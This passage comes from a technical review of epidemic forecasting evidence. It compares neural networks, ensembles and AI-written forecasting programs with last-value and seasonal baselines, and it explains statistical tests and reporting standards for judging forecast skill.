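| US RSV hospitalization rates | TusoAI's model without spatial information | 0.687 | 0.711 |

More history lowered the error by 11% on US cases and 2% on ILI, but raised it by 3% for respiratory syncytial virus (RSV). Even with more history, no neural network overtook the simple methods on admissions or Italian cases. The ARIMA model that performed best on admissions is a first-order autoregression, which is similar to the last-value baseline.

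These results suggest that the short window isn't the whole explanation, but they don't rule it out. They include only the winning methods, and a network that was far behind at 100 observations might have gained much more. Even 200 weeks is less than four years, so a network trained on ILI would still have data from only about four winters.

### Averaging over different diseases

The overall result hides a difference between seasonal diseases and COVID-19. In a supplementary comparison by Lyu and colleagues, the ratio of the spatial models' scores to the last-value baseline's averaged 0.87 for ILI and 0.80 for RSV, but 1.82 for 12 series from the COVID-19 period. The ILI average is more favorable to the networks than the lead-by-lead results are, perhaps because the summary uses selected models, so its exact values deserve some caution.

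In the same comparison, the type of disease fits the results better than reporting frequency does, although three weekly datasets are too few to separate the two. The average was 1.16 for the three weekly datasets and 1.82 for the 11 daily ones, but the low weekly average comes from two datasets, ILI and RSV. The third is deaths from pneumonia, flu or COVID-19, and the averages imply that the spatial models scored about 1.8 on it, as badly as on the daily series.

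For ILI, a seasonal baseline would also have made the networks' advantage less impressive.

| Dataset | Seasonal rule repeats | Last value, RMSE | Seasonal rule, RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| US ILI | The value 52 weeks earlier | 1.08 | 0.82 |
| US RSV hospitalization rates | The value 52 weeks earlier | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| US deaths from pneumonia, flu or COVID-19 | The value 52 weeks earlier | 0.58 | 1.09 |
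| US COVID-19 cases | The value from the same weekday | 1.03 | 1.12 |

On ILI, copying the previous year gave an RMSE of 0.82, about the same as the best spatial network with 100 observations (0.824). The two figures come from separate supplementary tests and may not cover exactly the same forecasts, but they suggest that the network gained little beyond what last year's season already provided. On the mixed deaths series, copying the previous year gave almost twice the error of repeating the last value.

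The share of forecasts that beat the baseline is also harder to interpret when cases are sparse. Zeros make up 52% of the Australian series and 38% of the Canadian one. If today's count and the target are both zero, the last value is exactly right, and a network that forecasts 0.2 does worse, even though such small errors hardly affect its RMSE. If this happened in 40% of forecasts, the network would have to beat the baseline in five-sixths of the rest to beat it half the time overall. Sparse data can't explain the whole result, because most models also had a higher RMSE than the last value.

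### A crossed experiment

The quickest check, which needs no training, is to recalculate the last-value forecast on EpiCastBench's 40 datasets and compare it with the published baseline. If the recalculated errors were much lower on the COVID-19 series, much of the contradiction would disappear. Researchers could then compare Chronos-2 and TimesFM with the corrected baseline.

To separate the remaining explanations, a study would run the same models on both collections of data, using every combination of fixed or rolling origins and short or full training histories. The models should include at least the last value, the seasonal rule, DLinear, an LSTM, a spatial network and both foundation models. Testing every combination could also detect effects that depend on more than one factor. For example, a longer history may help an LSTM only on seasonal diseases.

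| Comparison | Result that would support the explanation |
|---|---|
| One origin or many, with the same models and data | The last value loses from the original dates but not on average over many dates |
| 100 observations or the full history, scored on the same dates | The LSTM and spatial networks overtake the last value only with the full history |
| Daily counts or weekly totals of the same series | The networks do better against the last value on weekly totals |
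| Ordinary networks or foundation models, from the same origins | Only the foundation models beat the last value |
| Flu and RSV or COVID-19, with the same lengths of history | The networks beat the last value only on the seasonal diseases |

Each comparison has to use the same target dates, because a longer training history would otherwise move the test to a later and perhaps easier period. The study should also report each lead separately and train every network several times. To avoid testing the foundation models on data they were pretrained on, it would probably have to exclude most of the COVID-19 data in both benchmarks.

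Running Chronos-2 and TimesFM on the 11 datasets used by Lyu and colleagues would be the most informative single addition. Neither model needs retraining at each origin, so this would take much less computation than the original test. If they lost to the last-value baseline, their high ranks in EpiCastBench would mean only that they beat other models. If they won at most leads and during outbreaks, the 2026 results would support pretrained models but would still be evidence against networks trained on 100 observations.

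## Have neural models beaten simple baselines in forecasts made before the outcome was known?

Some neural models have beaten the last-value baseline in forecast hubs, but not reliably. Hubs are a harder test than experiments on past data because teams submit their forecasts before anyone knows the outcome. GT-DeepCOVID, a deep-learning model from the Georgia Institute of Technology, had 25% less error than the baseline in a 79-week evaluation of US COVID-19 death forecasts. Influpaint, a neural flu model, did 10% worse than the baseline in one season and 29% better in the next. Neither model had the lowest error relative to the baseline.

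### Why hub forecasts are stronger evidence

A team that submits to a forecasting hub can't train its model on the test period, choose settings after seeing the scores, or use corrections that hospitals later make to their counts. The hub sets the same targets for everyone and keeps both good and bad forecasts. A careful retrospective test can avoid most of these problems, but readers have to trust that the researchers avoided them.

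Hubs have weaknesses too. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* reports that teams submitted or changed 230 of the 3,555 sets of forecasts (6%) more than 24 hours after the deadline. The teams attested that they were correcting coding errors and had used only data available before the deadline. Teams also skip weeks and change their models during a season, so a hub score may combine results from several versions of a network. And hubs don't test models with one component removed, so their results can show that a neural model did well but not why.

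### COVID-19 deaths

The mortality evaluation compared 28 models on forecasts one to four weeks ahead, made between April 2020 and October 2021. It measured WIS and absolute error relative to the last-value baseline, adjusting for which weeks and states each team forecast. The table gives the scores of the baseline, two models with a neural component, and some of the other models.

| Model | Type | Relative WIS | Relative MAE | Outcomes inside 95% interval |
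|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hub ensemble | Combination of all eligible models | 0.61 | 0.66 | 90% |
| UMass-MechBayes | Transmission equations | 0.63 | 0.67 | 93% |
| Karlen-pypm | Transmission equations | 0.64 | 0.70 | 86% |
| GT-DeepCOVID | Neural network | 0.75 | 0.82 | 84% |
| MOBS-GLEAM_COVID | Transmission simulation | 0.77 | 0.78 | 71% |
| CMU-TimeSeries | Statistical time-series model | 0.78 | 0.80 | 77% |
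| UCSD_NEU-DeepGLEAM | Transmission simulation with a neural correction | 0.83 | 0.78 | 91% |
| Last-value baseline | Repeats the latest count | 1.00 | 1.00 | 88% |

GT-DeepCOVID clearly beat the baseline, but two models built on transmission equations beat the baseline by more. GT-DeepCOVID had a slightly better WIS than CMU-TimeSeries, a much simpler kind of model, but a slightly worse absolute error, so its small advantage in WIS came from its prediction intervals.

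DeepGLEAM uses a neural network to correct the output of GLEAM, a simulation of how people travel and infect one another. The correction left the relative MAE unchanged at 0.78 but made the intervals much wider. GLEAM's 50% intervals were too narrow, containing 37% of outcomes, while DeepGLEAM's were too wide, containing 70%. DeepGLEAM's relative WIS was also slightly worse. The two teams didn't forecast exactly the same weeks, so this is only a rough test of what the neural network added.

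Eleven models had a lower average WIS than the baseline one week ahead, and 19 did four weeks ahead. The baseline's average WIS was 35.8 at week 1 and 70.1 at week 4, while the best score was 24.9 at week 1 and 39.9 at week 4. The best score was therefore 30% below the baseline's at week 1 and 43% below it at week 4, although it rose by 60% between the two.

GT-DeepCOVID was also fairly consistent. The evaluation divided the period into four phases of the pandemic, and only GT-DeepCOVID, UMass-MechBayes, Karlen-pypm and the hub ensemble beat the baseline both one and four weeks ahead in at least three phases. This is better evidence than a single average, but four phases are a small sample, and errors in different states during the same wave aren't independent.

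Some of the models' advantage came from faults in the data. When a state added a backlog of old deaths to one week's count, the baseline carried the inflated figure forward. Most other models made no unusual errors after such weeks, perhaps because their teams adjusted the latest counts. A network can therefore outperform a last-value baseline just by ignoring a bad report, without predicting anything about transmission.

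### COVID-19 cases

Models did much worse at forecasting cases. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) evaluated 9.7 million forecasts made between July 2020 and December 2021 for one to four weeks ahead. Only seven of 22 models beat the last-value baseline on state forecasts, and 11 did on national ones. These counts don't support the abstract's claim that most case forecasts beat the baseline.

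The six models that beat the baseline at both levels include Microsoft-DeepSTIA, which combines a deep network with transmission equations, and LNQ-ens1, which combined two sets of decision trees with a neural network. LNQ-ens1 did best on most measures, but its team weighted these components by hand each week and stopped submitting in June 2021, before the Delta wave. Lopez and colleagues couldn't determine whether its success came from one of the components, the data or the manual weighting, so its success is weak evidence that the neural network helped.

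The models that lost to the baseline often did so because their prediction intervals were too narrow. Even when cases were rising or falling quickly, the baseline beat most of them because its intervals were wider. During the growth phases of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves, fewer than half of the outcomes fell inside the forecasts' 95% intervals.

Forecasts were also less accurate relative to the baseline in small counties than in large ones, and less accurate for states than for the whole country. This is unfortunate because local forecasts would be the most useful, but it is consistent with chance playing a larger role when counts are small.

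The hub dropped the longer lead times for cases and admissions from its main forecasts in September 2021. CDC stopped posting case forecasts that December, after repeated periods when too few outcomes fell inside the prediction intervals. In the last set it posted, the reported counts for most places fell outside even the 95% intervals at every lead time.

Chharia and colleagues found a similar result with a different measure, percentage error. Around two-thirds of the case models had a higher error four weeks ahead than a forecast of no change, though the result varied greatly between waves.

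| Period | Error of the no-change forecast | Models that beat both no change and a linear trend |
|---|---|---|
| July–August 2020 | 31% | 4 |
| September 2020–mid-February 2021 | 37% | 13 |
| Mid-February–late July 2021 | 74% | 32 |
| Late July 2021–mid-January 2022 | 47% | 17 |

The models did best in the third period, when the no-change forecast was least accurate. The number of models also differed between periods, so these counts aren't success rates.

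Teams also forecast different periods, which affects the overall ranking. The apparent winner, IQVIA_ACOE-STAN, had an error of 5%, but it covered only a short stretch in which the trend didn't change direction. MSRA-DeepST, a Microsoft model that combines machine learning with transmission equations, had an error of 34% over the whole record, compared with 48% for the no-change baseline. This is a second sign that a partly neural model could beat the baseline on cases, although the comparison doesn't adjust for which weeks each team forecast.

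### Why skill can rise or fall with lead time

Skill rises with lead time if the model's error grows by a smaller percentage than the baseline's. This is likely when forecasting deaths, because they follow cases by several weeks. Suppose 1% of reported cases die three weeks later, and the last three weekly case counts are 10,000, 12,000 and 14,400. There were 83 deaths this week, and a forecaster who knows the delay can expect 100, 120 and 144 in the next three weeks. The last-value baseline will be too low by 17, 37 and 61 on average. If chance adds a typical error of 10 to 12 deaths each week, the forecaster's RMSE skill is about 49% at week 1, 72% at week 2 and 81% at week 3. To forecast week 4, the forecaster must first predict next week's cases.

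Forecasters had no equally clear early signal for cases. They could extend the recent trend, but a trend is less informative further ahead. Suppose 70% of each week's change carries over into the next week's change, and the rest is a random shock. Even a perfect model's skill over the last value is then 29% at week 1, 24% at week 2 and 16% at week 4, so falling skill doesn't show that a model is badly made. In the earlier autoregression, a perfect model's skill instead rose from 3% at week 1 to 9% at week 4, because the series returned towards a known average.

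*Can auxiliary indicators improve COVID-19 forecasting and hotspot prediction?* (McDonald and colleagues, 2021) is a retrospective study of case forecasts. It tested autoregressions with and without extra signals from medical claims, symptom surveys and Google searches. The gain over a flat forecast was about 20% at best and shrank to about 10% at the longest leads. These weren't neural models, but they show how much improvement over the baseline was possible with recent cases and a few early signals.

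Forecast skill can fall faster when the trend changes direction. The death models generally forecast too few deaths while deaths were rising and too many while they were falling, and their prediction intervals missed the actual number more often at four weeks ahead than at one. In the case data, models often predicted at the peak that cases would keep rising. The last-value baseline did relatively well at peaks.

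### Flu, from 2014 to 2025

The record for flu forecasts is longer. *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* covers six seasons of forecasts for influenza-like illness (ILI) and four for hospital admissions, up to 2024–25. No type of model was consistently best. Statistical models generally did better than machine-learning and mechanistic ones in the ILI seasons, but the review found no consistent difference in the admissions seasons.

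Comparisons that group models into broad categories can't isolate the performance of neural networks. CDC's *FluSight 2023-2024 Evaluation*, for example, sorted models by keywords in their descriptions. Its category for artificial intelligence and machine learning included models described as "lstm" or "neural", but also those described as "random forest" or "Bayesian", so a conventional statistical model could be grouped with an LSTM.

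The ten-year review found that teams that had taken part for more years tended to forecast better, and the link was statistically significant in four seasons. If neural models came disproportionately from newer teams, inexperience with the data and the submission process could explain some of their disadvantage in a given season. The link could also arise because teams with poor models stopped taking part.

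The baseline was easier to beat in 2023–24 than two seasons earlier. According to the CDC, it did better than only nine of the 28 models. The FluSight ensemble did better than every individual model except UMass-flusion, which combines decision trees with a statistical autoregression and contains no neural network.

### Influpaint in real time and in a rerun

Influpaint's results show how much a neural model's performance can depend on the season and the type of test. In *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting*, Lemaitre and Lessler (2026) treat a flu season as an image, with weeks along one side, places along the other and hospital admissions as brightness. They train a diffusion model, a network that learns to turn random noise into realistic images. To forecast, they fix the part of the image that hospitals have already reported, and the network fills in the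 rest. Repeating this 512 times gives a range of possible seasons.

The team submitted Influpaint to FluSight for three seasons and later ran an improved version on two of them, using revised data up to each forecast date.

| | 2022–23 | 2023–24 | 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative WIS, real time | Not given | 1.10 | 0.71 |
| Rank by relative WIS, real time | 10th of 17 | 20th of 27 | 11th of 36 |
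| Rank by average WIS, real time | Not given | 24th of 27 | 1st of 36 |
| Outcomes inside 50% interval, real time | 36% | 29% | 15% |
| Outcomes inside 90% interval, real time | Not given | 72% | 53% |
| Rank by total WIS, rerun | – | 5th of 33 | 8th of 43 |
| Outcomes inside 50% interval, rerun | – | 48% | 51% |
| Outcomes inside 90% interval, rerun | – | 85% | 85% |

In 2023–24, Influpaint did worse than the baseline in real time and ranked near the bottom. In the rerun, it ranked fifth, and its total WIS was 6% lower than the FluSight ensemble's. Lemaitre and Lessler acknowledge that the revised data bias this comparison. Because the model had also been improved, the gap between the two results doesn't measure the effect of revised data alone.

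The rerun may also benefit from hindsight about the model's settings. The researchers compared versions of the model on the same two seasons and found that a training set of 30% real and 70% simulated seasons worked best. Total WIS was 9% higher with only real seasons and 12% higher with only simulated ones, which suggests that simulated epidemics can help when a network has only 20 real examples. But a forecaster in autumn 2023 couldn't have used that season's scores to choose the mixture.

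The real-time result for 2024–25 is more convincing, since Influpaint had 29% less error than the baseline. Its first place by average WIS is weaker evidence, because skipping weeks or places that are hard to forecast can lower the average. Relative WIS at least compares the model with a baseline. CMU Delphi's *season summary 2025* cites a public dashboard on which the best average WIS for flu was 128.6, from the model PSI-PROF. Influpaint's reported average was 97.9, so the two rankings probably covered different sets of forecasts.

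Influpaint's intervals were also much too narrow that season. Nearly half of the outcomes fell outside its 90% intervals, so a hospital that planned for the upper limit would have been underprepared far more often than it expected. Its rank by relative WIS was in the middle of the field in 2022–23, fell in 2023–24 and then rose.

### European hubs and foundation models

The evidence on neural models from European hubs is thinner. *Forecasting Seasonal Influenza Epidemics with Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2025) tested a network constrained by disease equations on the forecast rounds of Influcast, Italy's flu hub. The network's MAE was 2.28 in 2023–24, 15% below the baseline's 2.68, and 1.98 in 2024–25, 22% below the baseline's 2.54. The paper describes the forecasts as simulations of the hub's rounds, so they appear to be retrospective. The main finding of Bracher and colleagues' real-time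 study of Germany and Poland concerned an ensemble, whose advantage depended on the target and the baseline.

Much of the hub-based evidence on foundation models is also retrospective. Bracher and Funk cite the 2026 benchmark *From naive to foundation* as an example of work that uses revised data and mentions this only as a limitation. A full season of real-time submissions from Chronos-2 or TimesFM would be more informative than another ranking on archived data.

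### Ensembles are a separate question

Ensembles had the strongest and most consistent hub results. The COVID-19 death ensemble beat the baseline in every state and territory evaluated and ranked in the top half of models for more than three-quarters of its forecasts. It made the single best forecast less often than any other model, but it did well on average because it avoided large errors.

An ensemble can beat the baseline even if no single member is especially good. If two models have the same RMSE and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging their forecasts lowers the RMSE by 13%, because some of the errors cancel. A neural model that did no better than the baseline on its own could therefore still be useful in an ensemble, as long as its errors differed from those of the other members.

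An ensemble's success doesn't show that its neural members beat the baseline. The COVID-19 death ensemble combined GT-DeepCOVID with many mechanistic and statistical models, and measuring the network's contribution would require recalculating the ensemble's score without it. Ensembles that include a network can also fail. UVA-Ensemble combined an LSTM with an autoregression and a transmission model, and Chharia and colleagues found that it was the only ensemble that failed to beat the no-change forecast of cases in the second wave.

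### Forecasting programs written by AI

In the 2025–26 season, an ensemble of models written by a Google research team's AI system matched or beat the CDC hubs' ensembles in real time. The team's earlier results were retrospective.

*An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2025) describes the earlier system, ERA. A large language model writes a forecasting program, the system scores it on past data, and a search algorithm selects which programs the language model will try to improve next. For COVID-19 admissions, ERA chose a program for each forecast period based on its WIS over the previous six weeks. The forecasts covered 52 states and territories in 2024–25, but the researchers made them from data available on May 1, 2025. This introduced the leak from revised data described earlier, and that leak probably explains nearly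 all of the reported 11% advantage over the hub's ensemble.

ERA also rebuilt eight of the hub's models from short public descriptions, and six of its versions scored better than the originals. The two that did worse lacked outside data that the original models used. These results were retrospective too, so the new versions had an advantage over teams that forecast in real time. The claim that 14 of ERA's models beat the ensemble is based on only three forecast dates.

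The 2025–26 test is much stronger evidence. Martinson, Brenner and colleagues submitted forecasts for flu, COVID-19 and RSV during the season, using an ensemble of several AI-written models (*Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search*, 2026). The ensemble consistently matched or outperformed the CDC hubs' ensembles, and it also worked for RSV, which had little past data. Bracher and Funk report that it topped the leaderboard for all three diseases.

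This result is compatible with the leak in the 2024–25 test because the researchers had since switched from choosing a single model to using an ensemble, and Bracher and Funk note that relative performance can change markedly over time. The real-time success covers three diseases but only one winter.

The success of an AI-written ensemble isn't direct evidence that recurrent or attention-based networks forecast epidemics well. The language model is a neural network, but it only writes the program that predicts admissions, and that program can use an autoregression, decision trees, transmission equations or a neural network. Aygün and colleagues list an autoregression, a decision-tree model and an epidemiological model among the best individual entries in the COVID-19 hub, so an AI system searching for low error may well choose similar methods. Scoring each AI-written model separately in real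 time, and grouping the scores by method, would show whether the neural models contributed to the result.

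## What should a study show before its claim of better forecasting is accepted?

A model can have a lower average error than the baseline over one season by luck, so a study first has to show that the difference is larger than chance alone would usually produce. This is harder for forecasts several weeks ahead, because a year of weekly forecasts provides much less evidence than the same number of independent forecasts would.

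### Why successive errors are correlated

Suppose a forecaster with data up to November 7 predicts admissions for the week ending December 5, four weeks ahead. The error depends on everything unexpected that happens in those four weeks. The error of a forecast made a week later, for the week ending December 12, depends on the last three of those weeks and one new one. So if one forecast is much too low, the other probably is too.

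If the series is a random walk, last-value errors at lead h from origins k weeks apart have a correlation of 1 − k/h. At a lead of four weeks, the correlation is 0.75 for origins one week apart, 0.5 for two, 0.25 for three and zero for four. One-week errors are uncorrelated because no two of them include the same weekly change.

A test of two forecasters uses the score difference, the baseline's score minus the model's score for the same target. Its correlation from week to week depends on how the two forecasts differ. Suppose the model always forecasts 10 admissions more than the last value. If the baseline's error is e, the difference in squared error is e² − (e − 10)², or 20e − 100. This is linear in e, so it has the same correlations as e, which are 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. If the model's forecast is instead randomly above or below the last value each week, the correlation disappears. Real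 models tend to stay above or below the last value for a whole phase of an epidemic, so some correlation is normal.

### The Diebold-Mariano test

The Diebold-Mariano test, which economists devised for comparing two sets of forecasts, allows for this correlation. Write d<sub>t</sub> for the score difference from origin t, d̄ for its mean over N origins, and γ<sub>k</sub> for the covariance between differences k origins apart. At lead h the test statistic is

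$$\mathrm{DM}=\frac{\bar d}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\left(\gamma_0+2\sum_{k=1}^{h-1}\gamma_k\right)}}.$$

If the two forecasters are equally accurate on average, the statistic falls outside −1.96 to 1.96 about 5% of the time in large samples. The sum in the denominator corrects for overlap between forecasts. It stops at h − 1 because the errors of forecasts further apart don't reflect the same unexpected events.

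Dividing the covariances by γ<sub>0</sub> turns them into correlations ρ<sub>k</sub>, and shows how many independent origins the test is worth. With 52 weekly origins, a lead of four weeks and correlations that fall in a straight line to zero at lag 4,

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+2\sum_{k=1}^{h-1}\rho_k}=\frac{52}{1+2(0.75+0.5+0.25)}=13.$$

The same pattern gives 52 independent origins at lead 1, 26 at lead 2 and 17 at lead 3. In general it gives N/h.

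Correcting for dependence between forecast origins can make a significant improvement non-significant. Suppose a model's absolute error is on average 60 admissions lower than the baseline's, and the weekly differences have a standard deviation of 200. Treating the 52 origins as independent gives a standard error of 28 and a test statistic of 2.16 (p = 0.03). If the correction roughly doubles the standard error, to 55, the statistic falls to 1.08 and p rises to 0.28. The 95% interval for the improvement then runs from −49 to 169 admissions. A study would need about 350 weekly origins, or nearly seven years of data, to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of this size.

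In practice, the tester has to estimate the correlations from the same short series. The estimated variance can be negative, so some software gives less weight to longer lags. With the usual linear weights, the correlations in the example would imply 19 independent origins instead of 13, which makes the test too lenient. A common small-sample correction makes the test stricter by shrinking the statistic, here by about 7%.

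The correlation between score differences can also last much longer than the overlap between forecast periods. A network that forecasts a new variant badly may do worse than the baseline for months. If the correlation falls by only 10% a week, 52 weekly origins provide about as much information as three independent ones, and a correction that stops at lag 3 would miss most of the correlation. A simple check is to plot the score differences over time and look for long runs above or below zero.

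### Regions, seasons and training runs

Adding regions increases the information in a test less than it increases the number of forecasts, because waves often coincide across regions. If score differences in n regions have an average correlation of r, they carry as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent regions. With r = 0.5, ten regions are equivalent to 1.8 independent regions and fifty to just under 2. A test with 52 origins in ten regions has 520 four-week forecasts but only about as much information as 24 independent ones. A tester can account for the correlation between regions by averaging the score differences over all regions at each origin and applying the Diebold-Mariano test to the weekly averages.

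A block bootstrap gives a confidence interval for almost any measure, including relative RMSE. The tester divides the test period into blocks of consecutive forecast origins, draws blocks at random with replacement until they match the original period's length, and recalculates the measure. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Each block has to keep all regions together, or the interval will ignore the correlation between them.

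Resampled blocks should be much longer than the lead. Lyu and colleagues resampled months, which is reasonable at short leads. But at a four-week lead, under the straight-line pattern above, four-week blocks capture only 69% of the variance, so the interval is about 17% too narrow. Lyu and colleagues also combined results across leads by meta-analysis, which narrowed the intervals further if it treated the leads as independent.

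For flu, the natural block is a whole season, and few studies cover many seasons. Three seasons allow only ten different bootstrap samples. A permutation test, which swaps the labels of the model and the baseline at random and counts how often the difference is at least as large as the real one, has the same limit. Swapping the labels for whole seasons allows only eight arrangements with three seasons, so the lowest possible two-sided p-value is 2/8, or 0.25. A p-value below 0.05 requires at least six seasons. This standard is strict because it ignores everything that happens within a season. But weekly data from a single season can't show how much a model's performance changes between seasons, and Influpaint went from 10% worse than the baseline to 29% better in one year.

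A network's error also varies by chance from one training run to the next. Chandra and colleagues trained each network 30 times. For India, with cases from all the states as input, the bidirectional LSTM had an RMSE of 9,271 with a standard deviation of 1,438 between runs, and the encoder-decoder had an RMSE of 15,250 with a standard deviation of 6,356. If the errors are normally distributed across runs, a study that trained each network once would have about an 18% chance of ranking the two in the wrong order.

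However, all 30 runs forecast the same 135-day period. Extra runs make the average error in that period more precise, but they can't show whether the same network would have the lower error in the next wave. An interval that reflects only training runs is therefore too narrow for a general claim. One solution is to resample both runs and blocks of dates in the same bootstrap.

### Many models, many leads

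A study that compares 12 models with a baseline at four leads makes 48 comparisons. Even if no model truly differed from the baseline, two or three of these comparisons would on average be significant at the 5% level. Dividing the threshold by the number of tests keeps the chance of any false positive below 5%, but a comparison then needs a p-value below about 0.001 to count as significant. One or two seasons of data rarely provide that much evidence. It is better to name one main comparison in advance, with its model, baseline, lead and score, and to treat the others as exploratory.

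There is no agreed statistical test for comparing many forecasting models. Sherratt and colleagues evaluated 29 models but ran no Diebold-Mariano tests, explaining that it is unclear how best to apply them across many models. Panja, Li and colleagues (2026) used rank tests instead in *EpiCastBench*. Rank tests don't measure how large the differences between models are, and these ones don't measure how much the results would change with another forecast origin.

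Without any test, researchers can easily end up explaining differences that may be noise. Jafari and colleagues note that PatchTST pretrained on the general M4 collection rose from fifth place at week 1 to second at week 4, and suggest that M4 is particularly helpful at the longest lead. But the M4 version's mean squared error at week 4 was 0.677, compared with 0.678 for the third-place version, which was pretrained on flu admissions.

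### Counts or logarithms

Scores on raw counts give most of the weight to large places and peak weeks. Researchers can instead compare log(y + 1) with log(ŷ + 1), where y is the observed count and ŷ is the forecast, to measure proportional error. Adding 1 avoids taking the logarithm of zero.

| | Forecast | Observed | Error in counts | Error in logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large state | 9,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.11 |
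| Small county | 60 | 30 | 30 | 0.68 |

The state accounts for 97% of the total absolute error when errors are measured in counts, but the county accounts for 87% when they are measured in logs. Log scores also tend to make significance tests more sensitive, because a few peak weeks no longer dominate the variance of the score differences.

To score a quantile forecast on the log scale, the tester takes the logarithm of each quantile and calculates the WIS as before, without rerunning the model. Taking the logarithm of a mean forecast, however, doesn't give the mean on the log scale. If the possible outcomes are normally distributed on the log scale with a standard deviation of 0.5, their mean in counts is 13% above their median. A network trained on the squared error of counts, which learns to forecast the mean, will therefore seem to forecast too high when scored on logs.

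When counts are low, log errors can make small misses decide the ranking. A forecast of two admissions when none occur has the same log error, 1.10, as a forecast of 30,000 when 10,000 occur. Hospital staff who have to find beds need errors in counts, but log errors are better for judging how fast an epidemic is growing. Researchers should choose the main scale before seeing the results and report errors on both.

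### When models skip forecasts

Teams in a hub skip weeks and places, so their average scores cover different tasks. Sherratt and colleagues dealt with this by comparing models in pairs. For models i and j, let S<sub>ij</sub> be model i's mean score on the forecasts that both models made. With M models, including the baseline, model i's relative skill is the geometric mean of its score ratios:

$$\theta_i=\left(\prod_{j=1}^{M}\frac{S_{ij}}{S_{ji}}\right)^{1/M}.$$

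Dividing a model's relative skill by the baseline's gives the scaled relative skill. Despite the name, lower is better, and a value below 1 means the model beat the baseline. The R package that Bosse and colleagues describe calculates it.

Suppose half the weeks are easy to forecast and half are hard, and Model B submits only in the easy ones.

| | Score, easy weeks | Score, hard weeks | Mean of submitted scores | Scaled relative skill |
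|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 8 | 32 | 20 | 0.80 |
| Model B | 9 | – | 9 | 0.90 |
| Last value | 10 | 40 | 25 | 1.00 |

Model B has by far the lowest average score, but the pairwise method correctly ranks it behind Model A. But the method can't measure how Model B would have done in the hard weeks it skipped. If its score there had been 60, its total would have been 38% higher than the baseline's. A team can therefore still gain by skipping turning points, so a study should report which forecasts are missing.

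In *Collaborative estimation and evaluation of SARS-CoV-2 variant nowcasting in the United States*, MacArthur, Robacker and colleagues (2026) describe a hub where teams estimate each variant's share of infections from a month before the submission date to ten days after it. They compare models by scaled relative skill and score California separately, because two of the five submitted models covered only that state. The hub's baseline assumes the same variant shares in every state. Most of the submitted models, which included an ensemble of transformers, did about as well as this baseline or slightly worse.

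### Published standards and stricter conditions

The field's main reporting standard is the EPIFORGE 2020 checklist. Pollett, Johansson and colleagues (2021) developed it with a panel of 46 modellers and users of forecasts, and present it in *Recommended reporting items for epidemic forecasting and prediction research*. It covers what a paper should report, and they stress that it isn't advice on how to forecast. A study could follow the checklist and still have a weak test, as long as it described the test fully.

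Under Item 12, researchers should compare their results with a benchmark "where possible" and justify their choice. Suggested benchmarks include simple models such as an autoregression or seasonal averages. If a published model for the same target has already improved significantly on simple ones, researchers should use that model as the comparator as far as possible. For US flu admissions, this would mean using the FluSight ensemble. The item lists Diebold-Mariano and permutation tests only as options, and states that a new pathogen may have no suitable benchmark.

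The third column of the table below gives existing standards and hub practice. The conditions in the last column go further and are inferred from the evidence and calculations so far.

| Requirement | Reason | Published standard or practice | Stricter condition (inference) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results at each lead | A pooled score can hide a loss at the lead that matters | EPIFORGE item 13; the variant hub reports scores by lead | All leads come from the same trained model |
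| Several justified baselines | The easiest baseline depends on the disease and lead | EPIFORGE item 12 asks for one comparator | Last value, a seasonal or growth rule, and a fitted model, all tuned with equal care |
| Many origins | One date can favour either side | EPIFORGE item 10 asks for the time span and its justification; hubs collect forecasts weekly | The study states roughly how many independent origins it has at each lead |
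| Data as known at the time | Later revisions leak information | EPIFORGE item 4 asks whether forecasts were real-time or retrospective; the variant hub stores each week's data | Retrospective tests use stored versions of the data |
| Whole waves | Baselines do well on plateaus and badly on steep rises | EPIFORGE item 10, as above | At least two complete waves, with separate scores for turning points |
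| Uncertainty on the difference | A small gain may be luck | EPIFORGE item 12 mentions tests as an option | An interval that allows for overlap, regions and training runs |
| Probabilistic scores | Planners need to know the range of outcomes | EPIFORGE item 14; hubs score quantiles or samples | A proper score, plus the share of outcomes inside the intervals |
| Released forecasts | Others can check the scores and calculate new ones | EPIFORGE items 6 and 9 ask for data and code; hubs publish forecasts | Every forecast, with its origin, lead, place and quantiles |

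Results from the European COVID-19 hub show why a study should report results at each lead. Over all leads and countries, the ensemble's median WIS relative to the last-value baseline was 0.71. For case forecasts, it rose from 0.62 one week ahead to 0.90 four weeks ahead, so the ensemble had lost most of its advantage by then. For death forecasts, it rose only from 0.69 to 0.76.

To compare models fairly, a study should give each fitted model the same budget for trying out settings and the same earlier data to choose them on. Using the same settings for every model does not ensure equal care in tuning. Panja and colleagues gave every trained model an input window of 24 observations and otherwise kept the software's defaults, but so short a window could handicap the models on weekly data for seasonal diseases. Lyu and colleagues searched for good settings for their networks but fixed the ARIMA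 model as a first-order autoregression.

A study should cover at least two complete waves, because one wave can't show whether an advantage repeats. Two waves are still far too few to estimate the advantage precisely, so a study of two flu seasons should describe its result as a finding about those seasons.

Hubs handle revised data differently. The variant hub keeps the data available on each submission date and waits 90 days before scoring. It also leaves out days that already had some reported sequences at submission, so teams can't gain by copying the early figures. Sherratt and colleagues removed forecasts made around any observation that a later release changed by more than 5%. This prevents faulty data from distorting the scores. But forecasters can't know in advance which figures will change, so the remaining weeks may be easier to forecast than the ones they face in real time.

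The WIS is a proper score, which means that forecasters get the best expected result by stating their true beliefs. In the European hub, 41 of 48 models supplied the full set of 23 quantiles and only three gave no uncertainty, so probabilistic forecasts are normal practice there. Checking how many outcomes fall inside the intervals takes a lot of data. Even if a 90% interval is exactly right, three or more of 13 independent outcomes will fall outside it about 13% of the time. Bosse and colleagues advise against formal tests of calibration in most applied work because forecasts are often correlated.

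Released forecasts are probably the most useful item on the list because anyone can use them to fill gaps in the others, such as a missing seasonal baseline or log scale. Sherratt and colleagues also point out that time-stamped forecasts prevent teams from claiming success after the fact.

### Four studies measured against the list

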